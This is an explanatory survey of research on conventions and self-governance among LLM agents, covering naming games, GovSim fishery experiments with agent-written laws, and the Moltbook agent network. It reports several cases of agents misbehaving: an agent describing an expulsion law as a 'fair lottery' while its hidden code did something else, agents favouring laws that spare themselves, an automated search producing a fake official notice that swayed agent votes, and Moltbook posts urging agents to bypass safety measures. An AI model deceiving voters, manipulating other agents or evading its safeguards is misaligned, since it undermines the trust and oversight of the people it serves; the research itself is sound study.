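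The bias comes from how a model reacts to its history. After failing with Q and then with M, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M next 55% of the time. If it treated the two letters alike, it would choose Q 55% of the time after failing with M and then with Q, and M the other 45%. Instead, it chose M 85% of the time. A test of first choices can't detect this preference, because it appears only after two interactions.

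Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how the effect varies with group size. They extracted a model's choice probabilities for each of the 1,365 memories an agent could have, then ran simulations from those probabilities instead of querying the model each time. With "White" and "African", one of the socially loaded word pairs they used, GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000.

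Larger groups are more predictable because chance matters less in them. Among 24 agents, chance often gives one name a real lead. Among 10,000, it rarely moves either name's share more than a percentage point from half, so even a slight bias in how the model reacts decides the outcome. This bias can also oppose what single agents prefer. A single Llama 3.1 agent favours "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". Given the choice between "her" and "his", groups of Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his", although single agents of the four models hardly differed.

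Free discussion seems to have a similar effect. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, let agents exchange written messages and found that the final opinion depended on the subject and the models' built-in leanings, and very little on the agents' starting opinions.

So the agents didn't settle on M by accident, although no one deliberately chose it. The company that trained the model came closest to choosing it, presumably without realizing it.

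### How many dissenters can overturn a convention

Once every agent remembers only matches on one name, none has a reason to try another. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly groups held to a name by adding agents that always used the other one, regardless of the outcome. The table gives the smallest number of these committed agents that made the whole group switch.

| Model | Group size | To overturn Q | To overturn M |
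|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q for M with no pressure at all, so unanimous groups are not always stable. At the other extreme, 16 of 24 agents is a majority. Damon Centola and colleagues found a threshold of about 25% in a comparable experiment with people, published in 2018. The thresholds for language models don't cluster around a single value. Among the 11 models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two tipped at 20%, five needed 30% or more, two never tipped at any share tested, and two formed no convention to overturn.

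An owner can therefore change the group's rule without persuading anyone or having authority over the group, as long as she can supply enough stubborn agents. Whenever a stubborn agent meets one that hasn't switched, both lose 50 points. If there are too few stubborn agents, the group stays split and these losses never stop.

An agent can be stubborn without doing so deliberately. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when different models play the naming game, the stronger model's convention takes over, a result repeated across seven model families. Within a family, the models rank in the same order by influence as by strength. The paper's explanation is that language models repeat the majority name in their memory, and larger models do so more consistently. If the same holds between models from competing companies, the company with the strongest model might set conventions for everyone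 else's agents.

### A thousand agents and no reward

In August 2026, news reports, including Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), described an experiment in which about 1,000 agents agreed without instruction or reward. The research behind Öz's article is *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title.

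The agents start out evenly split between two meaningless options, *k* and *z*. A program picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others with the option each supports. The prompt calls the other agents "friends" and asks only which option the agent wants to support. After the agent answers, the program picks another. Agents have no memory and receive no reward. Because most models slightly prefer one label, the researchers swap the two labels at random as the simulation runs.

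Let *m* be the lead of one option, meaning its supporters minus its opponents as a share of the group. For nearly every model, the chance that an agent chooses that option closely follows

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

where *β*, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60 agents in 100 support *k*, then *m* = 0.2. With *β* = 0.5 the next agent picks *k* 55% of the time, and the lead tends to shrink. With *β* = 1 the figure is 60%, about the same as copying one agent at random. With *β* = 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo, it is 82%, and the lead grows quickly.

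Unanimity requires a majority force *β* greater than 1, since a stable majority can still leave a few dissenters. De Marzo and colleagues put the required force at roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size, or 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models the force falls as the group grows, so above some size it is too weak to reliably produce unanimity. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. A larger group could still agree by chance, but the expected time to agreement grows exponentially. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents kept splitting until they formed groups small enough to agree.

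The limit on group size was generally higher for models with better scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. However, the evidence at that size is thin. In the April 2025 version of the paper, GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree comes from a single run, and Claude's result is inferred from its majority force.

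The reason for the limit is also unclear. De Marzo and colleagues found no major loss of accuracy when models only had to count entries in longer lists, and they linked the decline to the social nature of the task. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examines the result and attributes it to perception. In that analysis, models read a three-to-one majority perfectly at any group size but lose track of slim majorities in long lists. If that is correct, showing each agent a tally instead of a list should raise or remove the limit.

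This explanation would also explain why group size has a different effect in the naming game, where large groups usually agree and their choice only becomes more predictable. A naming-game agent reads five past interactions, however large the group is, while De Marzo's agents have to read about everyone. De Marzo's experiment also swaps the labels, which cancels the preferences that make one name win repeatedly, so it tests only whether a group can agree, while Ashery's also shows what the group will agree on.

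De Marzo may be right in telling Öz that individually well-aligned agents can reach a bad collective state by conforming, but this experiment didn't test that, because it had no bad option for them to choose.

### Do the agents agree only because they share training?

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that Ashery's result can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces material from its training. The naming game has a long literature, and a model trained on it may know that players are supposed to converge and act accordingly.

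Ashery's team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model following a memorised solution would ignore the history of play and go to a predetermined symbol. Knowing that players converge also doesn't tell an agent which letter to pick. The original study included several controls that bear on this:

- The researchers shuffled the list of names for every agent at every interaction, so "take the first one" could not produce agreement.
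- They replaced letters with random six-character strings, and kept only pairs between which the model was initially neutral.
- They reworded the prompt as a story and as a list of bullet points.
- They examined a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests. It already favoured one of two random strings by the second interaction.

Biased agreement appeared with the new strings and with both new prompts. These controls make simple recall an unlikely explanation for the main result, in which groups began with frequent mismatches and ended in unanimous agreement.

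Without such controls, the objection can be correct. When Ashery's agents could use the whole alphabet, they converged on A because nearly every agent was inclined to choose it from the start. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies*, six models reached a convention at the earliest point the test could detect one. For the five whose records survive, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions. These agents had a focal point before they interacted. That still fills the vacuum, but these results don't explain much about how a convention emerges.

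The controls do not rule out a subtler version of the objection. Copies of one model share their reactions to every possible history, as well as any first preference. Flint's simulations show that a single model's reactions are enough to predict what a large population will do. Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence about agents from competing companies. The mixed populations in *Who Is the Influencer?* are somewhat better evidence because they contain more than one model, but different models have also learned from much of the same text.

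### When agents want different names

Now suppose half the agents earn 100 from matching on Q and 50 from matching on M, and the other half earn 50 from Q and 100 from M. Any match is still better than none, but each side has a reason to hold out for the one it prefers, as the robots' owners did when they had to choose who goes first.

*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) tested a conflict like this with agents on a network that had to agree on red or blue, when half preferred red and half preferred blue. The open-source models mostly failed to reach consensus unless agents could communicate with the whole group. For most of these models, communicating only with neighbours led to smaller agreeing groups than not communicating at all. One exception was Llama 3 8B, possibly because its strong bias toward red meant that its messages all favoured the same colour.

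Following the majority settles a naming game quickly, but it would be a liability when agents compete for limited resources. If ten cars need charging and each follows the majority to the same station, they all queue. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studies this kind of competition for charging slots, bandwidth and traffic priority.

### Learning a norm from whom others punish

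Before LLM agents were common, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, used punishment to try to resolve such conflicts between agents. In one of their two games, agents live in a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. Berries of each colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers, so all the agents do best when the field is nearly all one colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. All the agents also prefer eating berries to planting them.

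Agents can zap each other with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second zap soon after removes it for another 25 steps and takes away 10 of its points. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and can turn grey after eating, so others can see who is working and for which colour.

All agents see every zap and every time an agent could have zapped another but didn't. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent then gets a small bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it doesn't.

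This produced a bandwagon effect: if early random zapping hit grey agents or green planters slightly more often, the classifiers learned the pattern, the agents reinforced it, and planting green became an offence. On average, the main colour came to cover more than half the field, and the agents earned more reward than agents without the classifier, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They zapped about as often as before, so the gain came from choosing different targets.

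Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred to red or green. Once agents in these groups punished other colours, one that planted red on its own would only get zapped. The blue norm left every agent worse off, while a red field mainly hurt the agents that preferred green, which had not agreed to it.

The norms were only partly spontaneous, because the researchers built in the urge to punish as the group punishes and left only the content of the norm to the agents. They also stopped the classifiers from learning after a fixed period. When they let learning continue in their second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell, possibly because agents forgot how to treat an offence once nobody committed it. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did worse than agents with the full public record, but better than agents with no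 classifier.

In 2022, Raphael Köster and others from the same team found that agents in a foraging game learned to avoid a poisonous berry sooner if others punished them for eating it. The agents did better still when a harmless berry was forbidden too, because the pointless rule gave them practice in enforcement. The newcomer in *NormGym* has to work out a rule that others already enforce, whereas Vinitsky's agents had to create one while learning it.

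## GovSim, where agents write the laws of a shared fishery

The berry-growing agents could shape a norm only by punishing one another. Language-model agents can also talk, and researchers have begun to let them pass laws. Experiments on talking and lawmaking usually involve a commons, a shared resource that overuse will destroy.

Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) with the example of herders who overgraze a shared pasture because each gets all the profit from an extra sheep but suffers only a fraction of the damage. His main remedies were private property and state control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had managed shared resources without either. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers used to fight over the best spots. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on drawing lots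 each September for starting positions and moving one position along every day, so every boat got a turn at the best spots.

### How the models of 2024 fared

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim (short for Governance of the Commons Simulation) to find out whether LLM agents would work out limits of this kind for themselves. Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. A month goes like this:

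1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and publishes them.
3. The agents talk freely.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A group succeeds if its fishery lasts twelve months. The group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, from a full lake indefinitely, but no rule sets that limit. The agents can agree on a limit, but nothing forces them to keep to it.

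GovSim also has versions with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, which use the same arithmetic. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, lasting the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus lasted the year in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most models never lasted the year, and several used up the resource in the first month of every run.

Many of these failures came from a lack of foresight. When the researchers tested the models alone, none chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time. The researchers also added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that stocks would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This extended survival by an average of four months. They intended the sentence as a moral prompt to ask "what if everybody did that?", but it also gave the agents the correct limit, so it may have helped mostly by sparing them the calculation.

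Conversation helped too. Without it, the better models overused the resource by 22%. But agreements made in conversation were fragile. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle down, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one successful run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches.

### A fishery with a legislature

Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* adds binding laws to the fishery, in a version called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents fish for up to twelve rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish per round to survive. If an agent catches less, it draws on its savings. If those run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

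The stock changes according to

*S*ₜ₊₁ = min(*C*ₜ₊₁, 2 × max(0, *S*ₜ − *H*ₜ)),

where *S* is the stock before fishing, *H* is the total catch and *C* is the lake's capacity. In words, whatever the agents leave doubles, up to the most the lake can hold. For example, take a full lake with a capacity of 56. Five agents catch 7 each, or 35 in all, which leaves 21 fish, and these double to 42. If they do the same again, 7 fish remain and double to 14, enough for only two agents. Four agents, by contrast, would catch 28 and leave 28, which would double back to 56 every time.

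Rehm ran the game at three levels of scarcity.

| Level | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | Falls to 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | Falls to 28 | 35 |

Under duress, the early surplus is just large enough to cover the later shortage, so all five can survive if they plan ahead. Under fatal scarcity, fishing alone can't feed all five for twelve rounds, so the group has to lose a member or find resources outside the lake.

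After each round of fishing, the agents talk, and then each may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a common treasury and even which agents are in the game. The simulation first tests each law on a copy of the current situation. If it rejects a law, such as one that creates resources from nothing, the agent that proposed it gets up to two chances to repair it. The ballot then shows a one-sentence summary of each valid law and a list of what it would change immediately, such as which agents it would remove. If a majority approves a law, the simulation runs it every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

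So an agent can break a promise made in discussion but can't disobey a law. A law can still differ from what its author says about it. One law was described as a "fair lottery" to decide who would leave, but its code, which voters didn't see, ranked the agents by how long they had been in the game.

### What lawmaking achieved

Rehm ran each of eight models five times at every level, both with and without lawmaking. The table gives the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds with nobody starving.

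| Level | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

The paper calls this measure "intact-community survival". The name is misleading because removing an agent by law doesn't count against a group's score, so a group that expels four members and keeps one alive still counts as intact.

Each run with laws had a matching run without laws that started from the same random seed. Under abundance, 15 of the 40 pairs ended differently, 12 of them in favour of laws. If laws made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 3.5% of the time (*p* = .035). But Rehm ran six such tests, which made it more likely that at least one would produce a low *p*-value by chance. Correcting for this raises *p* to .211, too high to rule out chance.

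Results also varied a lot between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, which accounts for nearly half of the net gain. Mistral Small 4 dropped from three successes to one. Laws probably help some models when there is enough fish for everyone, but the experiment is too small to establish that. There was no significant gain at the two scarcer levels.

### Why the vote was a bottleneck

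The agents proposed 2,171 valid laws and passed 531 of them. Their votes depended heavily on what a law would do.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect later, if at all | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Agents that wrote removal laws rarely set out to expel a particular agent. About 98% of these laws gave a condition instead of naming anyone in the code, and the trial run showed which agents met it. Under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, agents voted for 66% of their own removal laws when the trial run removed only others and 19% when it removed them too. Qwen 3.5 122B had the widest gap, approving 85% of its own laws that removed a peer and 3% of those that removed itself.

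Self-interest isn't the whole explanation, though. Under fatal scarcity, agents that a removal law would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time, compared with 6% for those it would have removed. A voter could reasonably think that some of these laws went too far. Of the 118 removal laws that named victims at that level of scarcity, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once, even though a full lake could feed four. However, overfishing may have left too few fish for four by then.

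Only one of those 91 laws passed, by three votes to two. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The group that passed it was the only one of the 40 to get through fatal scarcity without starvation.

Rehm traces much of the failure to these votes. To test this, he let one agent enact laws alone, as a dictator that no law could remove. The success rate under fatal scarcity rose from 2.5% to 15%, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .062). Results varied by model. With voting, Qwen 3.5 122B proposed 50 removal laws, passed none and failed in every run. As dictator, it enacted all seven it proposed and succeeded in four of five runs. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano proposed no removal laws with or without voting, and failed in every run. The vote therefore seems to have been the obstacle for Qwen, whereas the GPT models never drafted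 a law that could help.

### What more reasoning or more money changed

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, raised success under fatal scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5% (*p* = .006). The agents passed 47 of the 156 removal laws proposed, compared with 5 of 147 without extended reasoning, and the two GPT models now proposed them too. All eleven successful groups removed members. They may have removed too many, since the runs that lasted twelve rounds ended with an average of only 2.2 agents.

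*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports the opposite effect in public-goods games, where reasoning models became free-riders, benefiting from a shared good without contributing to it. The results may differ because a free-rider in such a game still profits if others contribute, while an agent in a dying fishery starves along with everyone else unless the group acts.

A treasury of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5% (*p* = .002), the same as reasoning did, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. At its lowest capacity, the lake falls 7 units short of what five agents need each round, so the treasury can cover the shortfall for 14 rounds. With enough for everyone, few agents proposed removing a member. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the treasury, and with five of the eight models, no group succeeded. GPT-5.4 Nano produced no valid laws.

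Removing someone early may also matter. All seven groups that first removed someone in the opening three rounds avoided starvation, but only one of the six that waited until much later did. The sample is small, and the groups that acted early may have been in better shape to begin with.

### How the ballot changed the vote

Laws that postponed a removal passed more often, so Rehm took one such law from a game and replayed the vote. In a crisis, the law cuts every agent's catch to the minimum and expels anyone who still can't meet their needs. He changed only the stock level that counts as a crisis, so that the removal would happen either immediately or later. Models approved the law 8.3% of the time when the ballot named an immediate victim, and 54.7% of the time when the removal came later and the ballot named nobody.

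In the delayed version, two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when giving their reasons, so they weren't simply overlooking it. Showing voters the full code instead of the summary lowered approval of both versions, to 4.2% and 35.4%, but left a large gap between them.

A follow-up separated the effect of the name from the effect of the delay. The figures are approval rates.

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
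|---|---|---|
| **Removal now** | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| **Removal later** | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Delay made a bigger difference than naming an agent. Naming the voter cut support for a later removal from 54% to 15%, while naming another agent cut it only from 56% to 51%. The pattern varied by model, and GPT-5.4 Nano hardly ever approved a later removal that named no one.

The result fits James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people agree more easily on general rules when they can't tell whom the rules will hurt. Rehm goes further and concludes that the form of a choice determines what agents legislate more than their ethical beliefs do. But the two versions of the law differ in substance. One expels an agent today, while the other expels someone only if the stock falls to 10, which may never happen. In the games themselves, the agents enacted 66 removal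 laws that named nobody at the time of the vote, and the group later removed a member in only 24 of those cases. A voter can consistently oppose the first kind of law and accept the second as an emergency measure.

A separate experiment provides better evidence that wording matters. Rehm kept the law fixed and added a short note to the prompt. The law removed one named agent immediately. Under fatal scarcity, voters accepted their own removal 34% of the time with no note, 91% with a note about duty to the community and 2.5% with a note telling them to put their own survival first. The duty note also endorsed removal and promised a reward for sacrifice, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit.

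Support for removing another agent fell by 10 percentage points when agents read a note saying that the victim would not survive long, and by 28 points when they read a note allowing removal only after a documented violation and a prior warning. The law on the ballot met neither condition, so the agents may have been applying the rule in that note.

### Leaders, sanctions and agreed norms

Other researchers have added different institutions to similar fisheries. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had agents elect a leader each round from four candidates with different attitudes to the common good. The winner's policy guided the group, but every agent still chose its own catch. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total and lasted more than twice as long as groups without leaders.

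Elections may not fully explain why the elected groups did better. The candidates were members of the group, so between one and three agents in each elected group had instructions to care about others' welfare, while the leaderless groups had none. In the main GPT-4o test, permanent public-spirited leaders also did better than elected ones, but groups with a permanent selfish leader barely survived the first round. An election can protect a group from such leaders, and voters usually rejected selfish candidates.

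*Restitution Over Deterrence* tests votes against an agent that overfishes. A single greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds, and social pressure didn't stop it. When a majority vote could immediately return the outsider's catch to the lake, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the outsider worked less well, presumably because expulsion doesn't put back the fish it has already taken. Rehm's agents faced a harder vote because their lake was shrinking through nobody's fault, so there was no excess catch to return.

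Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents propose and vote on norms in ordinary language, without telling them how catches would affect future stocks. The program announced the winning norm, and agents could pay to punish others. Groups that only voted lasted an average of 27 of a possible 50 rounds, compared with about 18 for groups that could only learn from the most successful agents and 16 for groups that could do neither. Under these conditions, an agreed norm helped even though no program enforced it.

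Voters seem reluctant to use their own resources for enforcement. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that agents wrote through discussion with rules that an automated search evolved. In a public-goods game, one evolved rule required agents to spend a token punishing anyone who had contributed too little. Agents instead wrote a rule under which the system would deduct missing contributions "automatically", although nothing in the simulation did so.

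### Ostrom's principle and its limits here

Ostrom identified eight design principles in long-lasting commons. One is that most people bound by a rule can take part in changing it. Rehm presents the fishery as an executable version of this principle, and the program supplies much of what the other seven require.

| Ostrom's principle | In the simulated fishery |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | One lake and five members |
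| Rules that suit local conditions | Left to the agents |
| People bound by a rule can take part in changing it | Every agent can propose laws and vote |
| Monitoring of users and the resource | The program records every catch |
| Sanctions that start small and increase | The program takes back excess catch at a rate agents can change |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Discussion before each vote |
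| Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | The program carries out any valid law that passes |
| Several layers of organisation for larger systems | None, since there are only five agents |

Participation helps people partly because they know local conditions and partly because they are more willing to follow rules they chose. In a 1992 laboratory study by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups did best when they could talk and choose their own system of sanctions. Dante, in *Behavior in Silico*, reports reproducing the study's main results with language-model agents.

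Neither advantage matters much in GovSim-SelfGovern. Five copies of one model see the same lake, so they have little local knowledge to pool, and they can't disobey a law whether they chose it or not. They still need consent to pass a law, and it is hardest to get when the law would expel some of the voters. Ostrom's principles describe commons that lasted. They don't imply that a lake with food for four will support five, so this result doesn't refute them. The fishers of Alanya also had ten years to find a workable rule, while Rehm's agents had twelve rounds.

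### What the experimenter supplied

Each combination of model and condition had only five runs, so one lucky run changes a model's success rate by 20 percentage points. Most of the models were small, and even the stronger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well behind the best available when the paper appeared in 2026. Every group consisted of copies of one model, as in most of the naming games. Agents from different companies might trust each other less.

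The agents also started with a legislature. They had to fill a gap in the fishing rules, but Rehm had already decided who could propose a law, how many votes it needed, what it could change and who would enforce it. The program gave them the authority to expel a member. Agents that meet on the open internet have no such program and would have to agree on how to make decisions before they could vote on anything.

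Whoever writes the ballot can also strongly influence the result. In an exploratory test with Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm used an automated search to find a message that would win votes for removing an agent when fish were plentiful. The search produced a fake official correction claiming that fish were fatally scarce and that the agent had agreed to go. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37.

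## How agents govern themselves on Moltbook and in Emergence World

Rehm's agents had a legislature from the start and used it for at most twelve rounds. Agents on Moltbook and in Emergence World ran for weeks. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave them places to talk but no procedure for passing rules. Emergence World, a simulated town, gave ten agents a constitution and a town hall and ran for 15 days.

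### How an agent uses Moltbook

Matt Schlicht told his AI agent to build Moltbook, a social network for other agents (De Mooy, 2026, *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*). The site opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. People are only supposed to watch.

Moltbook agents typically run on OpenClaw, a program on the owner's computer that also handles jobs such as messages and coding. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how such an agent takes part:

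1. Its owner installs the Moltbook skill, a text file of instructions.
2. The file tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a scheduler that wakes it at regular intervals.
3. Each time it wakes for Moltbook, the agent downloads a checklist from the site and follows it. It reads the feed, may comment or post, and stops.

The interval was about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February.

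Researchers disagree about what the agents remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that they keep no memory between sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, credit them with individual memory. OpenClaw can store memories, so what an agent remembers may depend on how its owner sets it up. But even an agent with memory can't learn from a complaint it never sees. Until March, the checklist didn't include looking for replies to an agent's own posts, and 91.4% of posters never went back to their threads. In the naming game, by contrast, agents reached a convention because each remembered how its last few encounters had gone.

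### Whether the communities have norms

Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents were reported to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos against humanity. *Autoreflection* (2026) cites a post of 31 January that presents "Moltspeak", a language supposedly designed by six agents. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises research that found "liberation" rhetoric aimed at getting agents to bypass their safety measures. But anyone can post a manifesto or a new language on Moltbook, and no agent has to adopt it, so evidence of norms has to come from how the agents behave.

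Four studies looked for different things and reached different conclusions. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude that agents converge on norms and enforce them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement, and Li and colleagues found that agents hardly adapt to one another. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) attributes much of the activity to people.

| Study | Sample | What it looked for |
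|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 148,335 agents and 1.04 million posts over a month | Recurring types of post, and written complaints about violations |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 120,811 authors and 1.31 million posts over 40 days | Replies, votes and disagreement, and responses to new site instructions |
| Li and colleagues | A site with about 2.6 million registered agents | Lasting changes in what agents write as a result of interaction |
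| Ning Li | 55,932 agents and 226,938 posts over 14 days | Signs that a person had prompted a post |

Feng and colleagues used a program to group similar posts from the 189 communities with at least 100 posts. A language model then read ten typical posts from each group and judged whether they showed a clear norm. It found at least one clear norm in 130 of the 189 communities. The researchers checked the model against posts from mbc-20, a token-trading scheme whose commands are easy to identify by their format, and it recognised them almost perfectly.

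That check also shows that the measure counts thousands of agents posting the same command to create tokens as following a norm, even if none of them cares what the others do. A convention in Lewis's sense requires mutual expectations, and a norm in Bicchieri's sense also requires expected disapproval. Copies of a model that follow the same instruction file can produce similar posts without either.

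Agents' complaints about the token commands are better evidence. These commands made up 57% of all posts in the sample and 96% of those on 9 February. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme, including 305 complaints. Some came from communities that the commands had never reached. These agents did object to what others were doing, but the study doesn't establish whether anyone stopped because of the objections.

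Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost none of the usual signs of online disapproval. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and open disagreement made up 0.01% of the links they classified between comments and what those comments answered. About 60% of posts received no comment, compared with 66% in Feng's data. De Mooy puts the share at 93%, but Ning Li's paper reports a similar figure for comments without replies. These results are compatible with the findings on enforcement, where agents complained in a few hundred posts and hardly any did more.

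Li and colleagues compared the meaning of posts over time and found little sign that feedback or contact with other agents changed what an agent wrote. But Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most popular post and drifted further from their stated interests. Part of the increase in posting may come from timing, since an agent whose most popular post came early would have more posts after it anyway.

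Other evidence for norms has similar problems. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Manik and Wang studied 39,026 posts and took the rarity of toxic replies as a sign that agents regulate one another. But toxic replies could also be rare because companies train their models to be polite. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns of human communities among about 185,000 active agents, but such patterns don't show that the agents expect anything of one another.

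### How much of the activity people directed

Ning Li used the regularity of agents' posts to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. He calculated each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give more than 1. He classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

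He also traced six phenomena that had attracted wide attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, the site's design prompted another, and the evidence on the last was mixed. This weakens the case that Moltbook agents make rules unprompted, since an agent that posts a manifesto at its owner's request is only following instructions.

However, irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was involved. An OpenClaw agent wakes on schedule but decides each time whether to post. If it posts at random on a share *p* of its visits, its score is √(1 − *p*), so an agent that posts on half of its visits without human help scores 0.71, too high to count as autonomous. The score can't exceed 1 in this simple case, which supports treating higher scores differently. But an interruption can also push the score above 1. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours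 during the study, and twenty gaps of 4 hours plus one of 44 give a score of about 1.4. Unless the calculation left that gap out, the outage may explain why some agents were classed as "human-influenced".

The outage also provided a check, because owners had to log their agents back in. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This would be expected if attentive owners were running many of the irregular accounts. Timing was not significantly associated with two other possible signs of human involvement, the content of posts and the owners' profiles.

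It is also unclear how many people were behind the agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one account on the social network X for each agent with a linked owner, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The samples differ, since anyone could register agents in bulk without linking an X account. But one person can also open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked ones had a default picture and no biography. Ning Li found that four Moltbook accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

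### Rules written by the site

Moltbook's operators could change the instructions that every agent downloaded. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes from archived copies and compared activity before and after each. They conclude that hard limits change behaviour immediately, while advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. Their figures support a weaker conclusion:

- On 8 February, the site limited new agents to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community on their first day. Average first-day activity fell from 32.9 actions to 4.0, nearly all of them posts. But a limit of 20 comments can't explain a drop from about 29 other actions to fewer than one. The flood of token commands came the next day, so many of the newcomers were probably there only to create tokens.
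- On 14 February, the instructions banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main community. Daily crypto posts there fell by 83%, but their share of posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which means that other posts fell by about 79%. The crypto share later dropped to 15%, then rose to 53% after another change to the instructions.
- Around 1 March, a new checklist told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. It also made answering replies their top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part didn't rise during the four days of data.

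The operators seem to have been better at changing how much agents posted than at getting them to respond to each other. They also had authority over the site that the complaining agents lacked.

### A town hall and a duty to vote

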